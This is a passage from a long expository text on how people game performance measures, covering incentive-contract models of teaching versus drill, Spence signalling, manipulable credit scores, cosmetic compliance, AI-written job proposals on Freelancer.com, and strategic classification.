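| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

With the distorted test, the authority can get a surplus of at most 0.4, by paying 0.4 per point. With an undistorted measure, such as *M* = 2*a*, it could pay 1 per point. She would then choose 2 units of teaching and no drill, producing learning worth 4 at a cost of 2. The surplus would be 2, five times as large as with the distorted test.

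Learning goes up in every row of the table, even where the surplus is negative. An authority that looked only at learning would correctly conclude that higher stakes increase it, but the teacher would be exhausting herself with drill, and the authority would have to compensate her for that. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention this kind of waste in a footnote, where they say that if people can use up resources to manipulate a measure, the scorer should set the reward by weighing that waste against the real work the reward encourages.

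The fraction one fifth is the squared cosine of the angle between two arrows. One arrow, (2, 0), represents the effects of teaching and drill on the target, and the other, (1, 2), represents their effects on the score. The angle between them is about 63 degrees, and its cosine is 1/√5. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives this as a general result for two or more actions that are equally costly and do not affect one another's cost, as long as the worker doesn't mind risk. The authority gets the full surplus if the arrows point the same way and nothing if they are at right angles.

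The quality of the test depends on whether teaching and drill move the score in the same proportion as they move learning, not on the lengths of the arrows. If the exam board doubled every mark, the authority could halve the pay rate and the teacher would behave exactly as before, so a test that scored 10*a* would be as good as one that scored 2*a*.

In this example, *s* need not be a cash bonus. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers can have reasons to teach to the test even if nobody pays them for results. A school's managers may take good marks as a sign of a teacher's talent and raise her salary later, or use marks to decide who teaches which class. Some Amazon employees suspected their managers of using token counts in a similar way.

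### Why a good predictor can be a bad incentive

The economist George Baker argued that close correlation with the target is the wrong test for choosing a measure. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that a contract based on something other than the scorer's real objective will generally fall short of the ideal, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) described measures by two separate properties, distortion and risk.

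The teaching example shows how far correlation can mislead. Suppose that, before the authority attaches any reward to the test, teachers do different amounts of teaching out of conscientiousness and none of them drills. Every teacher's score is then *a* and her pupils' learning is 2*a*, so the two are perfectly correlated. A researcher who validated the test then would rate it highly. Yet once the authority starts paying for scores, it can get no more than a fifth of the surplus that an undistorted measure would give. The correlation was perfect only because nobody had a reason to drill, so the data could not reveal the effect of drill on scores. How much of the correlation remains once scores are rewarded depends on whether teachers differ in their ability to game the test.

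Luck can also produce a misleading correlation. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its parent firm's share price, which may move together closely because both rise in a boom and fall in a recession. But earnings reflect only what managers do for the short run, and a manager whose pay depends on earnings will neglect investments that would raise the share price later. Conversely, a test that measured 2*a* with large random errors would correlate poorly with learning but still give a teacher exactly the right incentives, provided she could tolerate the uncertainty in her pay. If she could not, the authority would have to weigh a distorted but steady measure against an undistorted but erratic one.

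Baker's argument suggests a way to detect gaming that nobody can observe directly. The authority can compare how closely the measure tracks the target before and after it introduces the reward. If the association weakens, that suggests people have found actions that change one without the other. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* sets out this method formally and applies it to data from a public-sector organisation. The method needs some record of the target, which authorities often lack.

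### When the target itself falls

So far learning has risen with the pay rate, because time spent on drill did not make teaching harder. But real teachers have limited time and energy. Suppose the cost is now (*a* + *b*)²/2, so that it depends only on the teacher's total effort. A unit of drill then adds as much to her cost as a unit of teaching but earns twice as much, so she does only drill. She chooses *a* = 0 and *b* = 2*s*, and no pay rate produces any learning.

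The arrows are still 63 degrees apart, but the surplus has dropped from a fifth of the ideal to nothing. Budde makes the general point that the effort a measure induces has to line up with the scorer's objective, and that effort depends on costs as well as on the measure. His version of the formula also covers cases in between. If each activity makes the other somewhat easier, for example with a cost of (*a*² + *b*² − *ab*)/2, the same test delivers about 57% of the ideal surplus. If each makes the other harder to the same degree, with a cost of (*a*² + *b*² + *ab*)/2, the test already delivers nothing.

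The scheme can reduce learning only if the teacher would do some teaching without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy a certain amount of work. Suppose this teacher happily does one unit a day without any incentive. If the authority asks her to spend it on teaching, learning is 2 and the score is 1. The authority then offers a pay rate of 0.1, and she switches entirely to drill and does 1.2 units a day. The score rises from 1 to 2.4, and learning falls from 2 to zero.

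The collapse is this abrupt only if she has no preference between teaching and drill, and most teachers presumably prefer teaching. Suppose that her cost still depends only on total effort, but that each unit of teaching gives her satisfaction worth 0.5. Without a bonus, she does half a unit of teaching, and learning is 1. At a pay rate of 0.4, she still chooses teaching, which brings her 0.9 per unit against 0.8 for drill, and learning rises to 1.8. At a rate of 0.6, drill brings her 1.2 per unit and teaching only 1.1, so she abandons teaching. Learning falls to zero, while the score rises from 0.9 to 2.4. An authority that tried the smaller bonus would find that it worked and might then mistakenly increase it.

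The target can also fall because the gaming is harmful in itself. Sears, the American retailer, paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits on the repairs that customers authorised. Gibbons reports that mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work, and that Sears abolished the scheme in 1992 after Californian officials prepared to shut the business down across the state. Each needless repair left customers worse off, even if it took no time away from useful work. The equivalent in the teaching example would be drill so tedious that each unit destroyed 1.5 units of learning. Even with the original cost function, learning would then be 2*s* − 3*s*, and would fall as the pay rate rose.

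The angle between the two arrows is then more than 90 degrees. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, uses such an angle to describe whole systems of competition. People who care only about the measure still do the target some good when the angle is below 90 degrees, but they harm it when the angle is larger than that. He suggests that the angle drifts towards 90 degrees as a system becomes more complex, because more can go wrong, but he offers this as a plausible assumption and has not measured it.

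### Looking as the standard requires

The drilling in these examples is a form of cosmetic conformity. Sociologists found the same behaviour when they asked why organisations have so many departments, plans and procedures that seem to have little to do with their work.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. A school with certified teachers and an official curriculum looks like a school, and parents and funders support it for that reason, whether or not the structures help anyone learn. If the structures get in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps them separate from that work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely and assume that everybody is acting in good faith. The organisation also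 defines its aims in terms it can easily satisfy. Hospitals, for example, define their aim as treating patients rather than curing them.

The target here is good work, and the measure is whether an organisation has the approved structure. Unlike the teacher in the model, nobody in Meyer and Rowan's account has to work out what a structure will earn. An organisation may copy its neighbours because everyone assumes that a serious organisation has a planning department. The two accounts therefore predict different responses to a cut in rewards. A teacher who drills for a bonus should stop when the bonus ends, but a planning department that people regard as normal could survive long after anyone has a reason to want it.

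In many areas of American law, a company faces less liability for its employees' misconduct if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. Courts and regulators cannot easily observe whether a programme prevents misconduct, but they can see a code of conduct, a training course and a telephone hotline. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct and argued that they may largely be for show. If so, the law deters misconduct too weakly, because companies escape part of the penalty, and encourages them to spend money on ineffective programmes.

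She had little evidence that the programmes worked or that they didn't. A hotline that works well may increase the number of recorded offences, so it is hard to tell an effective programme from a useless one by counting cases. Her argument about incentives doesn't depend on whether the programmes work. As long as the visible features earn the reduction in liability, a company that wants only the reduction has no reason to pay for anything else.

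The people who do the scoring can also follow a metric in appearance only. Manheim notes in *Building less-flawed metrics* that a company may claim to base promotions on metrics while its managers apply them selectively, which makes decisions based on other grounds look objective.

Structures that organisations adopt for show sometimes have real effects. A company that appoints a compliance officer to impress a regulator has hired somebody with a budget, professional standards and a career that depends on having something to do. Employees can quote a written policy to managers who never meant to follow it. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. The broadest increases followed when employers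 made particular people or committees responsible for results. Employers chose which programmes to adopt, so those that assigned responsibility may have been more committed from the start, but the difference suggests that some structures are much harder than others to keep purely symbolic.

An organisation can also put its formal rules into practice without doing much good. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school where accountability had been largely a formality and teachers had been free to run their classrooms as they liked. A new head began to enforce the rules and monitor lessons. This closed the gap between policy and practice, but it caused distress and open conflict among the teachers.

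## When does gaming destroy information, and when does it only raise all scores?

When gaming only inflates scores, adding the same number of marks to each, the ranking stays the same but the effort spent on gaming is wasted. For example, a teacher who earns 0.4 for each point spends effort worth 0.32 on drill that teaches students nothing.

But a maximum mark can spoil the ranking. Suppose pupils' learning at five schools is 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and gaming would add 30 marks to each school's score. On a test marked out of 100, the best two schools will both score 100, and the authority can no longer tell them apart.

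### When wasted effort reveals ability

Gaming can even create information if it is easiest for the people the scorer is looking for. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed this with education and hiring. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much schooling she has. In the paper's numerical example, schooling does not raise productivity, so it counts as gaming.

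In the example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers only a half, perhaps because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.2 to gain 1, so she doesn't get the schooling. A more productive worker spends 0.6 to gain 1, so she does. Employers expected schooling to indicate productivity, and now it does so perfectly.

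Any threshold between 1 and 2 would separate the two groups equally well. At a threshold of 1.9, the more productive workers would spend 0.95 each to convey the same information. Conveying it can also leave both groups worse off. If 30% of workers are of the less productive kind and employers ignore schooling, competition gives everyone the average wage of 1.7. With the threshold at 1.2, the more productive workers end up with 1.4 after paying for their schooling, and the less productive with 1. David Autor, an economist at MIT, concludes from Spence in his lecture notes that people may have good private reasons to disclose information that is worth less to society than it costs to convey.

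In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) calculate how much of the gain people waste in this way when ability varies continuously. In the textbook version, employers pay a worker what they believe her ability to be, and a worker of ability θ pays 1/θ for each unit of schooling. In equilibrium she gets θ²/2 units, which cost her θ/2, half of the θ she earns.

Doubling all wages doesn't change the share wasted on schooling, because everyone then gets twice as much schooling. Harder courses don't change it either, because workers take fewer of them and put more into each. If an extra 1% of perceived ability raises the reward by *b*%, and an extra 1% of real ability lowers the cost of a given amount of schooling by *c*%, the wasted share is *b*/(*b* + *c*). In the textbook version both are 1, so workers waste half the reward. If *c* were 3, they would waste a quarter.

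Competition for a fixed number of prizes increases the waste. In one simple case with a single prize, *N* candidates together waste (*N* − 1)/*N* of its value, which is half with two candidates and 90% with ten.

These figures compare workers' costs with a world in which they could prove their ability for free, which no employer can offer. They also leave out what society gains when firms know how able their hires are. In a version where firms invest more in abler workers, Frankel and Kartik find that the benefits of signalling exceed its costs if abilities vary widely enough, or if signalling costs abler people sufficiently less.

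### When people differ in gaming ability

Spence's result requires that people with more ability also find signalling easier. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), this need not hold, because people differ both in gaming ability and in their *natural action*, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them by it. The scorer sees a single number and cannot tell how much of it comes from gaming and how much from the natural action.

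Four invented schools show the effect. Without gaming, two would score 50 and two would score 60. One school in each pair is good at gaming, which adds 4 marks to its score at low stakes and 16 at high stakes.

| | Natural score | Score at low stakes | Score at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker school, can't game | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Weaker school, games well | 50 | 54 | 66 |
| Better school, can't game | 60 | 60 | 60 |
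| Better school, games well | 60 | 64 | 76 |

At low stakes, both better schools score above both weaker ones. Differences in natural score account for 86% of the variance in marks, and gaming ability accounts for the rest. At high stakes, the two schools that game well, one better and one weaker, get the two highest marks, so an authority that rewards the top half rewards skill at gaming. Natural scores now account for only 28% of the variance.

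With only four schools, the authority could learn the pattern and decode each mark, but with thousands of schools spread across every combination of the two traits, a mark of 66 could come from any of them. The mark still carries information, though. Frankel and Kartik say that higher stakes reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action, so someone who wanted to hire a good exam coach would find the high-stakes marks more useful than the low-stakes ones.

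They also find that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the original observers with worse information. Suppose that only banks look at credit scores, and then landlords and insurers start to look too. A good score is now worth more, so borrowers put more effort into raising it, and some are much better at that than others. The scores are still calculated in the same way, but they now predict repayment less accurately for the banks. The landlords have no reason to consider the banks' loss of information when they decide to check scores.

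### How strongly should decisions depend on the score?

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how a scorer should use a number that people can game. Suppose a lender wants to know how reliable each borrower is. Let η be the reliability a borrower would show if nobody scored her, and let γ be her gaming ability. The lender sees only her score, *x*, and offers terms of β*x*, which it wants to be as close as possible to η. The weight β determines how strongly the terms respond to the score.

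Raising her score by *b* points above its natural level costs the borrower *b*²/(2γ), and each point improves her terms by β. She stops when one more point would cost as much as it brings, which happens at *b* = βγ. Her score is therefore

*x* = η + βγ.

The lender's rule determines how much people game the score. If the lender ignores the score, β is zero, nobody games, and the score is perfectly accurate.

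For simplicity, η and γ are measured from their averages, so a negative γ means that a borrower games less than average. The average amount of gaming raises every score equally, and the lender can subtract it. If the two traits are also independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the scores is 1 + β², and reliability accounts for 1/(1 + β²) of it.

A borrower's terms miss her true reliability by β*x* − η, which equals β²γ − (1 − β)η. Squaring this and averaging over all borrowers gives an error of

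(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from relying on the score too little, and the second is the error from the gaming that relying on it causes. Frankel and Kartik also divide the error into the part due to information that gaming has destroyed and the part due to poor use of the information that remains.

| Weight β | Share of variance due to reliability | Error from lost information | Error from poor use | Total error |
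|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best with commitment) | 74% | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (repeated re-estimation) | 68% | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.74 (giving in to temptation) | 65% | 0.355 | 0.015 | 0.370 |
| 1 (naive) | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A naive lender uses data from before the score affected anyone's terms. Back then *x* was equal to η for every borrower, so the lender sets β at 1. Half of the variance in scores then comes from gaming ability, and the error is 1, the same as if the lender had offered everyone the same terms. The old data were perfectly accurate but did not show that this would happen, which is the trap in Baker's argument about predictors and incentives.

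When the lender notices that its predictions are wrong, it can gather new data and fit a new line. The best line for predicting η from *x* has a slope of 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.5 when β is 1. If the lender uses 0.5 as its new weight, borrowers game less, and the next set of data gives a slope of 0.8. Further rounds give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68. Anyone who keeps retraining a prediction model on the behaviour it has caused is repeating a similar process.

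When the lender's weight is 0.68, it matches the slope in the data it produces, so a statistician studying those data could not improve on it. The error has fallen from 1 to 0.318, and all of the remaining error comes from lost information.

The lender can reduce its error further by giving the score less weight than the best fit to its data would. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.63 reduces the error from lost information by about 0.034, because borrowers game less. Departing from the best-fitting line adds only about 0.010, because the departure is small. The total error is lowest at a weight of 0.59, where it is 0.289.

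The lender would find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59, because the best-fitting slope in its data at that weight is about 0.74. An analyst could correctly show that moving to 0.74 would cut the error to 0.258 if borrowers' behaviour stayed the same. But borrowers would respond with more gaming, and the error would rise to 0.370, leaving the lender worse off than if it had re-estimated the weight until it settled.

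The same model shows how much harm extra observers do. Suppose landlords begin to use the score just as lenders do, which doubles what a borrower gains from each point, so that *x* = η + 2βγ. Re-estimation settles at a weight of 0.5. Only half of the variance in scores comes from reliability, compared with 68% before, and the error rises from 0.318 to 0.5. A lender that could commit to a weight would choose about 0.42 and have an error of 0.46. The naive weight of 1 would give an error of 4, four times the error from ignoring the score.

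### What the result depends on

Commitment is the hardest condition to meet in practice. A dominant search engine could commit to giving little weight to features of a web page that owners can easily manipulate. A bank with many rivals cannot make a similar commitment, because any one bank has little effect on how much borrowers game and would only be making worse use of the data than its competitors. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat 0.68 as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and say the same of colleges that compete for students with test scores. Their model suggests that competition alone won't fix the problem, but that a regulator, or even collusion between the lenders, could make lending decisions more accurate.

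Scorers in the model must also use a straight-line rule. The 2021 paper defends such rules as simple, practical and easy to compare, though Frankel and Kartik (2020) acknowledge in slides for a talk on the same work that nonlinear rules can typically do better. The weight of 0.59 is the best only among straight-line rules, whereas 0.68 remains an equilibrium even when the lender and borrowers may choose any rule, provided the two traits follow a normal distribution.

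In the model, all of the extra effort is also gaming, and the lender ignores the burden this effort puts on borrowers. A government that cared about citizens' wasted effort would want a weight below 0.59. If the effort were useful, as when a pupil learns some mathematics while preparing for the test, the scorer would want a higher weight, possibly above 0.68. The best weight therefore depends partly on how much of the response is improvement, which the scorer usually can't see.

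Sometimes gaming ability is part of what the scorer wants to know. A firm that gives important work to whoever did best on the last project may want someone who can raise her output when it matters. If the firm's target is a weighted average of the two traits, with the variances used above, the advice reverses once the weight on gaming ability exceeds about 38%. The firm should then respond to the score more strongly than its data suggest, because stronger incentives make differences in gaming ability show up more in the score.

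Ability and skill at gaming may also be related. If abler people are better at gaming, as well-prepared pupils with good tutors may be, a high score is a more reliable sign of ability and the scorer's error is smaller. This partly resembles Spence's model. An online marketplace is more likely to have the opposite problem, since sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Mild gaming of this kind narrows the gaps between ratings, because the worst sellers gain the most. The marketplace may then do best by giving ratings even more weight than the naive rule does, to widen the gaps again. The best weight is still lower than the one that re-estimation would settle on.

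### Job applications after AI writing tools

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) is an unusually direct test of Spence's reasoning, because it studies an online job market where a signal suddenly took less effort to send. It uses internal data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small digital jobs and workers reply with a written proposal and an asking price. Writing a proposal for one particular job used to take more effort than sending a generic one. If good workers found that effort more worthwhile, employers could treat a tailored proposal as some evidence of a worker's quality. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, workers have been able to produce tailored proposals in seconds, and in April 2023 the platform added its own writing tool.

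The sample covers about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and about 2.7 million applications for them. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the proposals on nine criteria. Five of these, which counted double, concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post. The other four covered relevant skills and experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal copied almost entirely from another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's grades agreed with a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades agreed with each other. Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the post and her application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

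Before ChatGPT, the data fitted Spence's account well. When the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it usually scored higher. Among hired workers, those with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers behaved as if they knew this. Raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation increased the worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting her price by $25.67.

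Later proposals scored higher, but employers paid less attention to the scores:

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut equivalent to one standard deviation of score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in chance of five-star completion per point of score | +1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

Proposals written with the platform's own tool averaged 11.88. Among these, the ones workers spent longer on scored lower, so a high score no longer indicated effort. Effort still predicted whether a worker would complete the job well, but employers couldn't see it.

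This looks like severance as well as inflation, because the differences between scores no longer gave employers the information they wanted. Employers could easily have adjusted to a general rise in scores, and the proposals had not all become alike, since their scores varied more than before.

The finding about job completion rests on only 1,659 later hires, compared with 8,185 earlier ones, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the old one. It is less certain that the writing tools caused all of these changes, because AI was also changing coding work itself and the average number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert could see when workers used the platform's tool, which they did for 14% of later applications, but not when they used ChatGPT elsewhere. The timing supports their explanation, because the average score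 was stable before ChatGPT and jumped when the platform's tool arrived, even allowing for differences between workers.

In Frankel and Kartik's 2026 model, the difficulty of signalling makes no difference to the wasted share. If writing took everyone half as much effort, better workers could write proposals that were twice as demanding and still stand out. They can't do this once a tool brings the effort close to zero for everyone, because they no longer find writing easier than other workers do, so the signal carries less information.

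Some direct evidence supports this levelling. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform and found that access to its tool led to more closely tailored letters and more callbacks. Workers who had written less well before the tool arrived improved the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also reports that language models help weaker applicants most, but that the gains do not lead to more interviews, because the improvements are in standardised parts of the letter that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using such models placed more value on good letters written by people.

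In an interview about his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI writing tools can either flatten the differences between applicants or reveal skill more clearly. The result depends on the covariance term, meaning who gains most from the tools. If able workers get much more out of AI than others, their applications could stand out more than before.

Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate how the loss of signalling would affect hiring. In their model, workers choose a price and an amount of effort, and employers infer ability from the proposal. They fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals and left everything else unchanged. In the simulated market, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%. One reason is that more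 able workers also tend to have higher costs, so they struggle to compete when employers can judge little except price.

The total surplus falls by only 1%. Workers lose about 4% of theirs, while employers gain slightly because lower wages make up for less able hires. Workers also save the time they used to spend writing proposals, though most took no more than a minute or two.

The simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, but in 2024 employers still valued a better proposal more than half as much as they had before. The actual shift in hiring by then was therefore probably smaller than the simulated one, unless employers were slow to notice how uninformative proposals had become.

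## What changes when the score comes from a trained model?

The employers on Freelancer.com read and judged proposals themselves. Many lenders and some employers instead take their scores from a trained model. The scorer collects records of people whose outcomes it already knows, and a computer finds the combination of recorded features that best predicts those outcomes. A feature gets weight if it correlates with the outcome, whatever the reason.

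*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that fits an admissions model to data on past pupils. Studies have found that children do better at school if their parents own more books, so the model would give weight to the number of books at home. Parents who learned this could buy books and leave them unread. As in Baker's argument about incentives, the old data could not reveal this behaviour, because past parents had no reason to buy books for show.

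Scorers often respond by keeping the model secret. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is unreliable, because details leak and outsiders can work out a lot about the model from its decisions. The researchers instead ask how accurate a rule can be when everybody knows it.

### A pass mark that everyone knows

The model known as strategic classification is a game with two moves. The scorer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then changes her features if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the change. The scorer wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything, and because it moves first, it can allow for their response.

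Suppose 100 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the 40 who score 60 or more are qualified. Passing is worth 1 to each applicant, and each cosmetic point costs 0.1, so nobody will buy more than 10 points. (Assume that an applicant who would just break even goes ahead.)

| Pass mark | Who passes | Wrong decisions | Spent by the unqualified | Spent by the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
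| 60 | Everyone from 50 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 65 | Everyone from 55 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 70 | Everyone from 60 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 75 | Everyone from 65 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A pass mark based on past data would be 60, which lets in 10 unqualified people. A mark of 70 admits exactly the qualified, because an applicant with 59 points would have to spend 1.1 to reach it and gain something worth 1. But qualified applicants between 60 and 70 must now spend to look better than they are. Applicants spend 5 in total whatever the mark, and raising it from 60 to 70 shifts all of that spending from the unqualified to the qualified.

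Setting the mark at 70 makes every decision correct but makes the scores less informative. Everyone who started between 60 and 70 now scores exactly 70, so a university could not use the scores to pick out the better applicants in that range for scholarships.

Real models use many features, which makes the best rule harder to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for separable costs, where each position has a price and moving up costs the difference. The book example fits, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books and throwing books away is free. Hardt and colleagues also show that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast on large problems. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic, because they require that moving between any two positions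 be free in at least one direction. An applicant's address doesn't meet this condition, since moving house costs money both ways.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of how hard gaming was for spammers was only roughly right. They simulated the gaming, though, so the test does not show how real spammers would have responded.

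### Who pays for the accuracy

A stricter pass mark works well for the scorer, but in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) examine how it affects people who deserve to pass. They define *social burden* as the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to pass, whether or not she does so. In the example, the burden is zero at a mark of 60, about 0.03 at 65 and 0.125 at 70.

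They prove that this trade-off is general, provided that moving to a better position always takes some effort or money, moving further takes more, and moving to a worse one takes none. Any rule more accurate than the naive one then puts a greater burden on qualified people. They argue that scorers should usually choose something between the naive mark and the most accurate one. In one of their examples, an aid organisation is responding to a disaster. The people who qualify for help are often those least able to pay for better-looking paperwork, but false claims use up aid that others need.

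The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same true scores but pays 0.2 for each cosmetic point, perhaps because its members can't afford good advice. They will buy at most 5 points. With a mark of 70, qualified members of this group who started between 60 and 65 fail, while equally qualified members of the first group pass. Lowering the mark to 65 would admit them, but would also admit unqualified members of the first group. No single mark is right for both groups, and the scorer can set separate marks only if they know who belongs to which group and are allowed to use that information.

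Under a mark of 70, the second group's burden is 0.25, twice the first group's. Milli and colleagues show that if one group's costs are κ times another's and their qualified members have the same features, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the burden on the group with lower costs. Raising the mark therefore widens the gap whenever it adds to that burden.

The result depends on counting costs that people would need to incur but don't. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) counts only the costs that qualified people actually incur. By that measure, the second group seems better off than the first, with an average cost of about 0.06 against 0.125, because many of its members have given up. Milli and colleagues' definition is better for comparing groups, since it includes the costs that made those members give up.

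Groups can also start with different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the score required for a loan would therefore add more to the burden on Black borrowers, even if gaining each extra point were equally hard for both groups. Milli and colleagues used real scores and repayment records but had to assume how hard it is to raise a score, so their study doesn't measure how much money or effort borrowers actually put into gaming it.

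### Correcting a formula for manipulation

Many scorers use a prediction to set a price or a limit, so they have no pass mark to raise. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows how to correct such predictions for manipulation. The method assumes that the old data are free of manipulation, that the scorer publishes a linear formula and knows the cost of manipulation, and that this cost is the same for everyone.

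Suppose the formula gives 3 points for each unit of one feature and 1 point for each unit of another. Each point is worth 1 to an applicant, and adding *a* units to a feature costs her *a*²/2. She adds units to each feature until adding more would cost more than it earns, so she adds 3 units of the first and 1 of the second. This raises her score by 9 + 1 = 10 and costs her 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.

The rise equals the sum of the squared coefficients. Ridge regression, a common technique, keeps that sum small to stop a model from fitting random patterns in its training data, so it also limits manipulation. The scorer can remove the error by subtracting 10 from every prediction, but everybody still spends 5, because an applicant who stopped manipulating would be scored 10 points too low.

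The correction is different if the difficulty of manipulating a feature depends on the percentage change, as it might in company accounts, where a large firm can shift a given sum more easily than a small one. Suppose a feature's coefficient in the clean data is 2, and a published coefficient of 1 leads everyone to double the feature. Publishing 1 then gives the right predictions, so the scorer should adjust the slope and leave the constant alone. In general, the scorer can work out how people would respond to each candidate formula, apply those responses to the old data, and choose the formula that then predicts best.

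A statistician who cares only about accuracy has no reason to reduce the waste. Hennessy and Goodhart find that one who also cared about waste would shrink the coefficients further. Averaging different models also reduces waste. If one model's coefficients are 3 and 1 and another's are 1 and 3, their average has coefficients of 2 and 2, and each applicant spends 4 instead of 5.

All of this treats inflation, and not the severance that occurs in Frankel and Kartik's model, where people differ in gaming ability.

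### When the response is real

The applicants so far have only made themselves look better qualified. A scorer might prefer a rule that leads them to become better qualified, and the choice of features can help. Suppose an hour of study adds 1 mark to a pupil's exam and 1 to her homework. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds 1.5 marks to the exam alone, and an hour of copying adds 1.5 to the homework alone. If only the exam counts, she cheats. If both count equally, she studies, because an hour of study adds 2 marks in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. But if cheating and copying each added 3 marks an hour, no weighting would lead her to study, because she could split the hour between them and gain 1.5 marks on both.

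Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) show in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* that if any rule that rewards higher feature values can get people to put in the intended effort, a weighted sum of those features can too. The result applies to one person, or to a group with identical abilities, and assumes that people always make the best choice for themselves. It leaves open what to do when the scorer can only accept or reject.

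The teacher in this example knows that studying produces learning and copying doesn't. Someone who scores people with a trained model usually doesn't know which of the model's inputs cause the outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming by cause. A person improves if she changes something that causes the outcome, and games the score if she changes something that is only correlated with it.

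"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that any method for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial problem of causal inference. For example, children from homes with more books may do better at school because the books lead them to read, or because educated parents both own books and help with homework. Both explanations could produce exactly the same records. Rewarding books would improve children's education if the first is true, but would only lead families to acquire more books if the second is. A method that could always determine whether to reward books would therefore also determine whether books help children, which can't be done from past records alone.

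The scorer can learn more by experimenting. If a lender changes the weight on a feature from one month to the next, it can see whether the borrowers who raise that feature in response also become more likely to repay. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier work that uses changes in published rules this way, but notes that that work covers only numerical predictions, not decisions to accept or reject.

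The best pass mark, like the best weight on a credit score, depends on how much of the applicants' response is real improvement. In the example with 100 applicants, the best mark is 70 if the points they gain are cosmetic. If half of every gained point is real, the best mark is 65. Everyone who started at 55 or above then passes, and the applicant who started at 55 and gained 10 points has a true level of 60. If the points are entirely real, the original mark of 60 works perfectly, because the people who started between 50 and 60 become qualified in order to pass.

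Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove a similar result for a single feature. The best threshold lies between the naive one and the one designed for purely cosmetic responses. They assume that people who reach a given level in response to the rule are as likely to be qualified as those who were already there. This assumption may be reasonable for coursework or job training but would be wrong for the unread books, so the scorer has to know which case applies.

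### Rewarding improvement over time

If gaming the score takes less effort than improving, people who face a single decision will game it. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that this can change when people face a series of decisions, because skill lasts from one decision to the next, while points from gaming have to be gained again each time.

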